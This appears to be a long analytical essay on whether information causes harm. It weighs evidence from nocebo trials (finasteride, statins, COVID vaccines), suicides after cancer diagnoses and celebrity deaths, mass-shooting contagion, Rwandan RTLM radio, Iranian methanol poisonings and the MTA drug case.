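*Finasteride 5 mg and Sexual Side Effects* (Mondaini, Gontero and colleagues, 2007) tested the effect of a warning on 120 Italian men aged 45 to 65 with enlarged prostates but no sexual problems. All of them took finasteride, which shrinks the prostate, under the name "X compound". The doctors told one randomly chosen group that the drug might cause erectile dysfunction, reduced libido and problems with ejaculation, but that these were uncommon. They told the other group nothing about sexual side effects.

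After a year, 24 of the 55 warned men who completed the study (44%) reported at least one sexual problem, compared with 8 of the 52 unwarned men (15%). Erectile dysfunction affected 31% of the warned men and 10% of the unwarned men. The relative risk for any sexual problem was about 2.8. Because the men were assigned to the groups at random, the warning probably accounted for about two-thirds of the problems among the warned men (an attributable fraction of 65%).

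The results exclude 13 men who dropped out. Even if all 13 had been unwarned men with sexual problems, the rates would have been 44% among warned men and 32% among unwarned men, so dropouts could not explain the whole difference. A more serious weakness is that the study measured outcomes only by questionnaire, and warned men may be more likely to notice or mention a change. But expecting sexual failure could easily cause it, and erectile dysfunction caused by worry is still a real harm. The harm was mostly temporary. Six months later, only three men still had erectile dysfunction, and treatment resolved it.

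The trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how many of the unwarned men's problems came from finasteride. Not every warning has such a large effect. According to *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, describing acupuncture's risks in more alarming terms did not significantly increase complaints among patients with chronic back pain.

### Statins, placebos and empty bottles

Statins lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks, but many people stop taking them because of muscle pain and other complaints. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports the full results of SAMSON, a British trial in 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Each participant received twelve one-month bottles in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their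 symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. The placebo therefore added 7.4 points and the statin 8.3, and Howard and colleagues calculate that the placebo reproduced 90% of the increase. Symptoms led people to stop the tablets early in 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months. Scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin and 60% of those when they stopped the placebo. Patients who feel better soon after stopping a statin may therefore be wrong to blame the drug.

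The researchers calculated the 90% figure by pooling participants' scores before dividing, a change they made on independent advice. They had planned to calculate a ratio for each participant, but some people had fewer symptoms on statins than on nothing, which made their ratios meaningless. The planned method gave an average of 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. A late change to a trial's main outcome is normally a reason for suspicion, but here the three monthly averages support the same conclusion without any ratio.

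SAMSON also excluded people who had suffered dangerous reactions, and it tested one dose of one statin on people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks. Its results therefore provide little evidence about rare or slow injuries.

SAMSON did not vary what participants knew, either. They all already believed that statins made them ill, which they could have learned from a leaflet, a newspaper, a friend or their own earlier experience. The trial shows that expecting symptoms from a tablet can produce them, but not how much of that expectation came from published information. The finasteride trial does isolate the effect of information, because the doctors' warning was the only planned difference between the groups.

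### What a placebo group can't show

More than half of the placebo score in SAMSON was there even when people took nothing. Without the empty bottles, a researcher who divided the placebo score by the statin score would have got 94% and might have wrongly blamed expectation for all of it. As *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* explains, a similar trial, StatinWISE, had this limitation because its 200 patients alternated between statin and placebo, with no untreated periods.

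The same problem affects a widely quoted figure about COVID-19 vaccines. Haas, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials*, combined 12 trials with 45,380 participants. After the first injection, 35% of placebo recipients and 46% of vaccine recipients reported at least one general symptom, such as headache or fatigue. Haas and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and concluded that "nocebo responses" accounted for 76% of such symptoms after the first dose, and for 52% after the second.

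They use the term for every symptom in the placebo group, including headaches that people would have had that week without an injection. None of the comparisons included people who filled in the same checklist without having an injection, so nobody can tell from these trials how much of the 35% came from expectation. A safer conclusion is that about three-quarters of general symptoms after a first dose would have occurred without the vaccine's active ingredients.

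The individual symptoms are more revealing:

| Symptom | Placebo, first dose | Vaccine, first dose | Placebo, second dose | Vaccine, second dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 19.3% | 28.5% | 16.2% | 43.0% |
| Fatigue | 16.7% | 26.3% | 14.9% | 43.1% |
| Fever | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| Swelling at the injection site | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 8.6% |

People given a placebo often had headaches and fatigue, which only they could feel, but almost never had fever or swelling, which someone else could check. If expectation alone often caused fever, fever should have been more common in the placebo groups.

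### Changes that instruments can measure

Some nocebo studies have found changes in the body. *The Nocebo Effect* describes an experiment in which patients with asthma received a drug that normally opens the airways, but believed it would narrow them. Their airways narrowed. When the researchers instead gave them a drug that normally narrows the airways and described it as one that opens them, their airways opened. The narrowing in the first case was a brief physical harm, although the information was false.

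*Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald et al., 2019) describes two experiments on the effects of receiving genetic test results, which millions of people now buy. The researchers analysed volunteers' genes but chose at random whether to tell each person that they had a "high-risk" or a "protected" result for a trait related to obesity, so some results were true and others false. In the first experiment, 116 people received a result about their capacity for exercise and then exercised. In the second, 107 people received a result about how readily they felt full and then ate.

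The volunteers' bodies changed in the direction of the result they received. The result affected their heart and lung function during exercise, how long they could run, and bodily measures of fullness after eating. Some of these effects were larger than the differences associated with the genes. This is good evidence that believing a medical claim can alter the body, whether or not the claim is true.

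Running for a shorter time in one test isn't evidence of injury, since it does nobody lasting damage. A gap between people given bad news and people given good news could also arise because the good news helped. The effects may also not last or carry over to ordinary life. *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* describes a trial in which 569 healthy English adults received standard lifestyle advice, either alone or with a real genetic or phenotypic estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes. Eight weeks later, the genetic estimate had made no significant difference to their objectively measured physical activity. *Psychosocial Effects of Receiving Genome-Wide Polygenic Risk Information* notes that earlier studies of genetic results for diabetes and heart disease had not found adverse effects, but that there were few such studies.

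*Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* draws a similar distinction for side effects. In the five studies it reviewed on the subject, patients mainly reported more symptoms or blamed the treatment for them, rather than showing measurable physical deterioration.

Reported symptoms can still lead to physical injury if people stop a treatment they need. A patient might read about muscle pain, feel it, stop taking a statin and have a heart attack that the drug would have prevented. Howard and colleagues say that most people who start statins stop taking them, usually because of side effects, and that more than half of the potential benefit is lost. SAMSON had far too few participants to measure effects on heart attacks, but stopping needed treatment may well be the most harmful consequence of the nocebo effect.

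### Deaths just after a cancer diagnosis

The most striking evidence on deaths comes from people who have just received a cancer diagnosis. Researchers cannot ethically give people such diagnoses at random, so they rely on records. Fang and colleagues (2012), in *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis*, studied more than six million Swedes from 1991 to 2006. In the first week after a diagnosis, the suicide rate was 12.6 times that of people without cancer, and the rate of death from cardiovascular disease was 5.6 times as high. Over the first year, the suicide rate was 3.1 times as high.

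The relative risk is higher for suicide, but far more patients died of cardiovascular disease. In the first week after a cancer diagnosis, 29 patients killed themselves and 1,318 died of cardiovascular disease. The published rates imply about 600,000 newly diagnosed patients, so roughly one in 21,000 died by suicide that week and one in 450 died of cardiovascular disease. If the relative risks are right, about 27 of the suicides and 1,080 of the cardiovascular deaths were excess deaths compared with similar people without cancer.

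Other countries show the same pattern for suicide, though usually over longer periods. *Suicide Risk Among Individuals Diagnosed With Cancer in the US, 2000-2016* found about seven times the expected number of suicides in the first six months after diagnosis, and no excess after five years. *Risk of Suicide After Cancer Diagnosis in England* (Henson, Brock and colleagues, 2018) found a rate only 20% above that of the general population over the whole follow-up, or 0.19 extra deaths per 10,000 patients per year. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the 2026 review *Suicide Risk and Associated Factors in Patients with Pancreatic Cancer* cites a study that found nearly ten times the expected number of suicides in the first two months.

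### Is it the news, the disease or the treatment?

Newly diagnosed cancer patients differ from other people in at least three ways: they have heard frightening news, they have cancer, and they may be having treatment. Treatment is the least likely explanation for a peak in the first week because many patients have barely begun it, although some have surgery or an invasive test to get the diagnosis.

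Fall, Fang and colleagues (2009), in *Immediate Risk for Cardiovascular Events and Suicide Following a Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, examined these alternatives in 168,584 Swedish men with prostate cancer. They too found a peak in the first week after diagnosis, when the relative risk of suicide was 8.4, based on only 11 deaths. Excluding men who had had prostate surgery did not change the cardiovascular results.

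The disease is harder to rule out as the cause. A tumour that has grown for years doesn't become more dangerous on the day a pathologist identifies it, but doctors may find it because the patient's health has collapsed. Such a patient might die of heart failure that week even if nobody mentioned cancer. Fall and colleagues therefore excluded men who had been in hospital during the month before diagnosis, and the results stayed the same. They also checked hospital admissions for diabetes and osteoarthritis, which bad news should not immediately cause, and found no increase.

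Fang and colleagues largely confirmed their main results with a case-crossover analysis, which compares different periods in the same person's life. This method removes the influence of lasting traits, such as a history of depression or smoking, because the person has them in both periods. A sudden decline in health could still affect the results.

Some details suggest that the cancer itself contributed to the cardiovascular deaths. Among the prostate patients with no earlier heart trouble, the relative risk in the first week was 4.8 for heart attacks but 18.3 for blood clots. Cancer makes blood clot more easily, so fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fang and colleagues also found larger increases for cancers with a poor prognosis, but patients with these cancers receive worse news and are also sicker, so either could explain the difference.

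The timing is also less conclusive than it looks. Fall and colleagues took the dates of diagnosis from the cancer register, which records when the pathologist identified the cancer. The patient may have heard days or even weeks later. They argue that this delay would make their estimate of the effect in the first week too low, which is correct if the news causes the deaths. But a man who died before he heard the result cannot have died because of it. If he died because he was terrified while he waited, the suspicion of cancer harmed him, not the diagnosis.

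The decline in risk over the following years is only weak evidence that the news causes harm, because the sickest patients die and leave a healthier group behind. The drop within a few weeks is stronger evidence. Pain, disability and the burden of treatment usually build up over months, so if they were the main causes of suicide, we would not expect the risk to be highest at the start. The news, or the fear of it, is therefore the best explanation for most of the early excess of suicides. It probably also causes some of the cardiovascular deaths, but nobody has shown what share.

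The counterfactual test must also compare telling patients they have cancer with a realistic alternative. Patients who weren't told would still have cancer, and most would eventually work out that they were seriously ill, perhaps too late for treatment. Some of the deaths might still have happened, but later.

### Informed consent and the wording of risks

Doctors have an ethical duty to tell patients the risks of a treatment before they agree to it, but telling them can make some of the harms more likely. *Positive social modeling attenuates nocebo side effects*, a 2025 study, describes side-effect warnings as both necessary for informed consent and a cause of side effects. *The “Are You OK?” Paradox*, a 2026 review of how health workers talk to patients, links detailed or warning-focused disclosure to more reported symptoms and to patients abandoning treatment.

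Not warning patients about side effects would be a poor solution. The unwarned men in the finasteride trial had fewer problems, but they could not decide whether the sexual risks were worth taking. Uninformed patients may also fail to recognise a dangerous reaction. Statins, for example, can in rare cases cause severe muscle breakdown, and a patient who develops it needs to know that the drug may be responsible. Most proposals would therefore change how doctors describe risks, or let them withhold only minor ones.

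*Value of the Run-In Period*, a 2026 analysis of a Colombian drug trial, describes a proposal called "contextualized informed consent", in which doctors tell patients about the nocebo effect and let them choose whether to hear about minor side effects. This respects the patient's choice better than silence does, but the patient has to decide without knowing what the doctor would leave out. It also helps little if a leaflet in the box lists every side effect.

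Doctors can instead give the full list of side effects and explain the nocebo effect alongside it. Pan, Kinitz and colleagues (2019), in *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect*, tested a short information sheet about the effect on 44 people with frequent headaches, all of whom unknowingly took a placebo. Haas and colleagues cite this experiment and a small study of patients taking antidepressants for gut disorders as early evidence that the explanation helps. Haas and colleagues suggest telling patients that people in the placebo group had similar symptoms, probably because of worry. Doctors who do this hide nothing from patients, but a placebo group alone isn't enough to show that worry was the probable cause.

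Changing the emphasis seems less promising. For example, a doctor can say that nine in ten people have no side effects rather than that one in ten does. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports three experiments on such wording. The wording affected people's reactions in the first experiment, which only involved descriptions of side effects. In the other two, which were laboratory experiments with a placebo cream, the warning was a small part of a longer procedure, and people hardly perceived the wordings differently.

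Leaflets could also give the rate of each symptom on placebo, which Howard and colleagues say is conventionally left out. *Sexual dysfunction associated with 5α-reductase inhibitors in the treatment of androgenetic alopecia*, a 2026 review, gives figures for the lower dose of finasteride that men take for hair loss. In two year-long blinded trials, 1.4% of men on the drug had erectile dysfunction, compared with 0.9% on placebo. A leaflet with both numbers would be more informative and less frightening than one with only the first. Patients' own results may be more persuasive still. After the SAMSON trial, staff went through each participant's results with them, and six months after the trial ended, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again. There was no comparison group, so some might have restarted anyway.

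Rewording can do much less for a cancer diagnosis, because the fact itself is frightening and the patient needs it to choose a treatment. Fall and colleagues recommend carefully monitoring newly diagnosed patients' mental health. Their findings suggest this support should start in the first days after diagnosis, and it may need to begin while patients are still waiting for the result.

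## Do news reports and broadcasts lead to suicides and violence?

News reports of suicides are sometimes followed by further suicides, and some broadcasts have probably led to killings. The size of these effects is hard to measure because researchers can't ethically choose at random which towns hear about a suicide or a call to kill. They have to look for differences in coverage that arose for reasons unrelated to suicide or violence. The table lists their study designs roughly from weakest to strongest at ruling out other causes.

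| Design | What researchers compare | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak report | Harm before and after a rumour spread | Almost anything else that changed at the time |
| Clustering model | Gaps between attacks and the gaps expected by chance | Any other cause that comes in waves |
| Interrupted time series | Deaths after a report and deaths projected from the earlier trend | Other events in the same weeks, or a bad projection |
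| Competing news | Attacks after heavy coverage and after coverage that a bigger story displaced | Effects of the bigger story itself |
| Broadcast reception | Violence in places a signal reached and in similar places it missed | Terrain that affects violence in other ways |

### Suicides after a celebrity's death

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough review of suicide reporting. It includes 31 usable studies from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, and bases its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. Its rate ratios are the suicide rate after the reports divided by the rate expected without them.

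| Reporting | Outcome | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of a celebrity | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 14 |
| Suicide of a celebrity, with the method | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 11 |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 5 |

Most of these studies used an interrupted time series. Researchers estimate the trend and seasonal pattern in a long series of daily, weekly or monthly death counts, then project both past the date of the report. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual count and the projection. Suppose the projection is 560 suicides in the four weeks after a famous person's death, and the actual count is 633. The rate ratio is 1.13 (633 divided by 560), and there are 73 excess deaths.

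If suicides were already rising faster than the model projects, the estimated effect of the news will wrongly include the extra rise. It will also include the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks, such as a financial crash. Because the data cover a whole population, they don't show whether the people who died had seen the reports. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say that these designs cannot test causality.

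Celebrity suicides are still a good subject for this method, because they are sudden and happen at scattered dates. Coincidence might explain a rise in suicides after one of them, but it is unlikely to explain rises after many of them, in different countries and decades. Daily figures are stronger evidence, because few other causes of suicide change overnight. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) found that suicides in South Korea from 2005 to 2018 rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. People also reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own sex, which a general worsening of the national mood would not explain.

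The effect also depends on the type of celebrity. In the BMJ review, suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other famous people. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, reports that the suicides of entertainers and politicians prompt imitation but those of notorious villains and business leaders do not. This fits the theory that people are influenced by those they identify with.

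The true average may be smaller than 13%. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rated none of the 31 studies as having a low overall risk of bias, and studies with small or null results seem to be missing from the published literature. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and dropping two of them reduced the estimate to 10%. But some of the "celebrities" were regional politicians most people had never heard of, and including them would lower the average. The results varied so much between studies that no single figure applies to every case.

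If suicides rise by 13%, the extra deaths make up about 12% of the total, so the reports may have played no part in most of the deaths that followed them. The review also covers only the first two months, so it can't show how many of the extra deaths would otherwise have happened later.

### Does it matter if reports give the method?

The 30% rise in suicides by the reported method has two possible explanations. Some people who would have died anyway may have switched to that method, and others may have died who would otherwise have lived. The first explanation alone would leave the total number of suicides unchanged, but the total rose. Switching can also increase deaths if it leads people away from methods they would probably have survived.

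Information about methods is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. If a method normally accounts for a fifth of suicides, a 30% rise in its use adds only 6% to the total, which is less than half of the 13% rise. This calculation is rough because the 30% and 13% figures come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that a celebrity's example influences some people whatever the method, as Bostrom's role model hazard would predict.

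The result for general reporting does not show that ordinary reports are safe. The rate ratio of 1.002 is for a single extra article, and researchers usually looked only at the following day or week. If the effects of articles multiply, 50 extra articles would give a ratio of about 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.49. That range includes a substantial benefit and a very substantial harm. The five studies also combined every kind of article on the subject, from sensational accounts of a death to advice on getting help.

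### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, an American series about a teenage girl's suicide, on 31 March 2017. It is fiction, but the argument about it shows how much the results of an interrupted time series depend on its projection.

Jeffrey Bridge's team reported in 2019 that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 rose after the series was released and stayed above the forecast for the rest of the year, with the rise confined to boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, analysed the same 60 months of data with a different model. He also found a rise among boys in April, but it was no greater than the rise in March, before the series was available. Among girls he found a smaller rise, confined to April, that was not statistically significant. Suicide among young people had been increasing since 2008, and among males aged 15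 to 19 the rate rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. Romer argued that the original forecast had missed this acceleration and that Bridge's team had wrongly attributed it to the series.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March, that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that their models had allowed for trend and season. They added that a second, independent team had found a rise in suicides among both sexes up to age 19. Romer (2020) responded in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that Twitter discussion of the series rose sharply only in April, and that Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably before 6 April. He added that the forecasting model assumed a straight-line trend although the real one was curving upwards, and that the second team's data also showed a significant rise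 among young males in March.

Romer has the better argument about timing. Trailers would have to be about as dangerous as the series to explain the March figures, and Bridge's team had expected girls to be affected most. But Romer did not show that the series was harmless. Monthly totals cannot distinguish a rise in late March from one in early April, and he recommends repeating the analysis with weekly data.

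*Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* also cites some evidence about an earlier step in the causal chain. Internet searches related to suicide rose by 19% in the three weeks after the release. These included searches for methods and for helplines, so the increase could reflect both people in danger and people looking for help. Further reviews may not add much because, according to *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of work on the series, reviewers have repeatedly cited the same few original studies, nearly all of them American.

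### Reporting that may prevent suicides

If reports can cause suicides, better reports should reduce them. The World Health Organization and many national bodies ask journalists not to glorify a suicide, discuss the method or report the same death repeatedly. They also recommend saying that suicide is preventable and telling readers where to get help. For example, people in the United States and Canada can call or text 988, and those in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123. Bereaved families are now suing over chatbots, which these guidelines don't cover.

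The best-known test of such guidelines took place in Vienna, where newspapers in the mid-1980s covered suicides on the underground dramatically. Experts issued guidelines in 1987, and the papers toned down their reports. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck reported in 1998 that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of 1987, then stayed low. The years of low numbers are more persuasive than the sudden drop, because cities tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007) later estimated, from an interrupted time series, that Austria as a whole had about 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines.

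Some coverage may help prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whose friends talk him out of suicide. In a study of Austrian newspapers, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) found that suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but had not acted on it. This was an association, so it does not establish that the articles caused the fall.

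Romer and his colleagues carried out a survey on the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Some of the more vulnerable viewers who watched the whole season were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched it, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway were worse off. Viewers who were already getting worse may have been more likely to stop. But if the results are causal, the programme harmed some viewers and helped others.

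### Do mass shootings spread?

Mass killings are too rare for researchers to measure the effect of each one as they do with celebrity suicides. They look instead at how the attacks are spaced. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, used a self-exciting model, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. In simplified form, the expected number of attacks per day at time *t* is

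λ(t) = μ + Σ (n/τ) e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum covers every earlier attack, at times tᵢ. Each attack directly triggers *n* further attacks on average, and τ is the average duration of this effect. If *n* is zero, attacks do not affect one another. For mass killings with firearms (at least four people killed), Towers and colleagues estimated that *n* was at least 0.30 and τ was 13 days.

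Triggered attacks can trigger others. With *n* at 0.30, each spontaneous attack leads to about 0.43 more (0.30 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on). Contagion would then cause 43 of every 143 attacks, or 30%.

Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek objected in 2017 that the clusters could be due to chance, because random events bunch together more than people expect. The data they examined contained 232 mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013, an average of one every 12.6 days. If these were independent, about two-thirds would still be followed by another within 14 days, so a journalist could find an apparent copycat for most of them even without contagion.

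Towers and two of her original co-authors replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (2018). They showed that contagion and chance predict almost the same proportion of attacks within 14 days, so a test based on that proportion can hardly distinguish them. The two theories differ in the first few days, when there were more attacks than chance would predict. The contagion model scored 260.8 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity and gives better models a lower score. The chance model scored 272.3, which is a large difference.

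This is good evidence against the claim that the clusters are pure chance, but it does not show that news coverage caused them. The model uses dates but no information about what anyone watched or read. Anything that raises the risk of violence for a week or two, such as a holiday period, could produce the same excess. Even if attackers do influence one another, they may do so in different ways. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) distinguishes contagion, in which coverage incites someone to attack, from imitation, in which attackers learn from their predecessors. An attacker may study a massacre from years before, which a model with a 13-day effect would not capture.

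To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers need something that changes the amount of coverage but doesn't otherwise affect shootings. In *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (2018), Michael Jetter and Jay Walker used natural disasters in other countries, because an earthquake that kills many people abroad leaves less time on American television news for shootings at home. They compared coverage on ABC's evening news between 2013 and mid-2016 with later shootings, and found that more coverage led to more shootings over the next four to ten days. They estimated that average coverage caused about three mass shootings a week, or 58% of the total.

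This design is much better at excluding other causes, since a foreign earthquake is unlikely to affect an American gunman except through the news. The 58% is less convincing than the direction of the effect, because disasters displace only some of the coverage and the figure depends on extrapolating from slightly less coverage to none. The 58% also concerns a much more common kind of event than the killings Towers and colleagues studied, and the two percentages are not estimates of the same thing.

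### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them, and an international tribunal later convicted the station's founders. According to *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), the station also broadcast accurate information, including where to find particular people and the licence plate numbers of people trying to escape.

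Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate the station's effect. A hill can block the signal to one village while a neighbouring village receives it clearly. He predicted reception in 1,065 villages from the transmitters' positions and a digital map of the terrain. He then compared villages in the same small district, adjusting for each village's altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on which hills happened to be in the way.

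Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by counting prosecutions in the local courts that dealt with the genocide. Villages with full reception had 62–69% more people prosecuted for violence than villages with none. Most villages had little or no reception, so the estimated national effect was much smaller, at about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. He attributes about 16,000 militia members to reception in other villages up to 10 kilometres away and 6,000 to reception in their own village.

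Two checks support his result. Reception of the much less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no significant effect, so a radio signal alone was not enough to increase violence. A household survey taken after the genocide also found that mothers had lost more children in places with better RTLM reception. The survey is important because prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part. If most of a village's Tutsis had died, for example, there may have been few witnesses to accuse anybody.

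Danning objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. The data imply that only about 20% of people lived within range, yet 34% of households owned a radio. Farmers may have taken radios to fields on higher ground, where the signal was better, and neighbours gathered to listen together. He also tested whether reception helped a model predict which of two villages had more prosecutions. The model was right 64.4% of the time with reception and 64.5% without it.

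Neither point is decisive. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make a real effect look smaller, so Danning's first objection would explain the result only if the errors were related to violence. Something that caused a tenth of the violence could easily make little difference to such predictions, because so many other things vary between villages.

A more basic problem is that the sources disagree about which transmitter was stronger. Yanagizawa-Drott, using information from a Rwandan government agency, puts the one on Mount Muhe at 1,000 watts and the one in the capital, Kigali, at 100 watts. But Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, cites a radio technician who told the tribunal that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, the reception map is wrong in much of the country.

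A later study with new coverage data did not confirm the main finding. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they describe as more accurate measures of both coverage and participation, and found no significant association between the two. They did find that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. They suggest that the broadcasts helped bring together enough people to start the killing locally but did not affect how many eventually joined in.

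### What the killers said

Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 Rwandan prisons in 2002. When asked whether radio had led them to take part in the genocide, about 85% of the 176 who answered said no. Nobody named radio as the main reason. Most said they were recruited face to face by local officials or by groups of violent men who went from house to house.

These answers may be compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. About 15% of the men said that radio had led them to take part, which is more than his 10%. If a broadcast led a militia leader to recruit ten neighbours, all ten could truthfully say that a person had persuaded them. Those who said radio had incited them were also more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence, although the most hostile men may have chosen to listen to RTLM. Prisoners also had reasons to shift the blame onto the radio or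 the authorities.

Straus's evidence on timing more strongly challenges the popular belief that radio drove the whole genocide. Most of the killing took place in the first month, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. The record is limited, though, because only four transcribed broadcasts are known to come from the first month.

The 10% figure is therefore too uncertain to rely on. There is better evidence that RTLM helped start violence in some places and helped killers find particular victims. Straus says the tribunal listed about ten cases, mostly around Kigali, in which the station named people or places that were then attacked. The link from broadcast to death is unusually direct in these cases, but he acknowledges that the attacks might have happened anyway. Militias had other ways of finding people, and a single case can't be compared with a similar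 village where hills blocked the signal.

### Methanol poisoning in Iran

In early 2020, false claims spread in Iran that drinking alcohol or disinfectant could prevent or cure COVID-19. A huge outbreak of methanol poisoning followed. Methanol is an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill people who drink it. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* reports cases in every province and deaths in 26 of the 31. It also reports that in some regions the poisonings killed people at a higher rate than the virus did.

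The rumour was not about methanol, and most of the evidence suggests that people were trying to buy ethanol, the alcohol in ordinary drinks. Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues (2020) say in *Double trouble* that the outbreak was "seemingly triggered" by the false claims, and cite local news reports that bootleggers disguised industrial alcohol to meet the higher demand. Real ethanol would not have protected anyone from the virus, but it would not have caused methanol poisoning either. If somebody believed the rumour and died after drinking disguised methanol, both the rumour and the sellers' fraud caused the death.

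Apart from the rumour, the pandemic also increased demand for alcohol because health authorities recommended alcohol-based hand sanitiser. Shops ran out, and some sellers then passed off methanol as ethanol for disinfecting. *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality* describes counterfeit sanitisers that contained methanol. True advice about hygiene may therefore have contributed to the conditions for the outbreak by helping to create a shortage that fraudulent sellers could exploit.

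Some people would have died of methanol poisoning without either message. *Global event-based surveillance of chemical incidents* finds outbreaks in almost every region of the world, most of them among people who did not know they were drinking methanol. Tolls tend to be higher where alcohol is expensive or not widely sold, and Iran bans it for most of the population. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* calls the 2020 outbreak unprecedented, so the usual trade in illegal alcohol can't account for all of it. But the rumour, the shortage and the fear of the virus all came within weeks of each other, and no similar population went through the pandemic without hearing the rumour.

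The rumour probably did cause many of the deaths, since it led people to drink alcohol when they might not otherwise have done so. Nobody can calculate how many without knowing why each victim drank. Doctors can ask the survivors, but in a country that punishes drinking, a patient who had wanted a drink might well say he was trying to protect himself from the virus.

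## Have published research and instructions been used to kill?

People have died after others used published chemistry or weapon instructions, and in several cases the link from the text to the deaths is well documented. It is much harder to show that the deaths would not have happened without the text, because the people who used it often had criminal experience, a teacher or plenty of other written sources.

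### MTA: a rat study and six deaths

The best-documented scientific case is that of MTA, a chemical relative of the drug ecstasy, which David Nichols describes in *Legal highs* (2011). In 1982, his group at Purdue University began studying how ecstasy acts on the brain, because they thought drugs like it might help in psychotherapy. They examined many similar molecules, including MTA, and published three papers on its effects in rats between 1992 and 1997. One suggested that MTA might treat depression, perhaps better than the drugs then on sale. Without Nichols's knowledge, other people made MTA and sold it in tablets called "flatliners". By 2002, six deaths had been associated with it.

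Nichols doesn't cite a confession from the makers of MTA, so the evidence that they read his papers is indirect. His laboratory had shown that MTA felt like ecstasy to rats, and he thinks this was the only reason anyone made it for people. The choice of molecule also suggests a link, because an illicit chemist looking for a substitute for ecstasy has many candidates and is unlikely to have picked by chance one that a laboratory had recently singled out. Nichols also mentions a *Wall Street Journal* article about a European entrepreneur who searched the scientific literature for new drugs to sell and had found Nichols's work "especially valuable". The article appeared years after the MTA deaths, and it shows that some drug makers work this way but not that the makers of MTA did.

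The tablets could plausibly have caused the deaths. MTA makes nerve cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger, and stops the body from breaking it down. The excess can cause serotonin syndrome, which is sometimes fatal. But Nichols says that some of the people who died had also taken other drugs, or very large doses of MTA. MTA could still be a cause when someone had taken other drugs, since they might have survived those drugs alone. But the other drugs make it uncertain whether MTA, and therefore the papers, caused all six deaths.

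Without the papers, the same customers would still have wanted something like ecstasy, and dealers would have sold them another drug. The papers may therefore have changed which drug people took rather than whether they took one. That could still have caused deaths, because MTA's double effect on serotonin made it a particularly dangerous substitute.

The papers also contained a warning. Nichols says that a knowledgeable person who read them carefully might have realised that MTA was dangerous to swallow. The makers apparently acted on the finding that made the drug attractive and ignored the warning. If so, the most hazardous part of the research was the comparison with ecstasy, because it showed them which molecule was worth making. This is closer to an idea hazard than a data hazard, and an editor who removed only the laboratory methods might not have prevented any harm.

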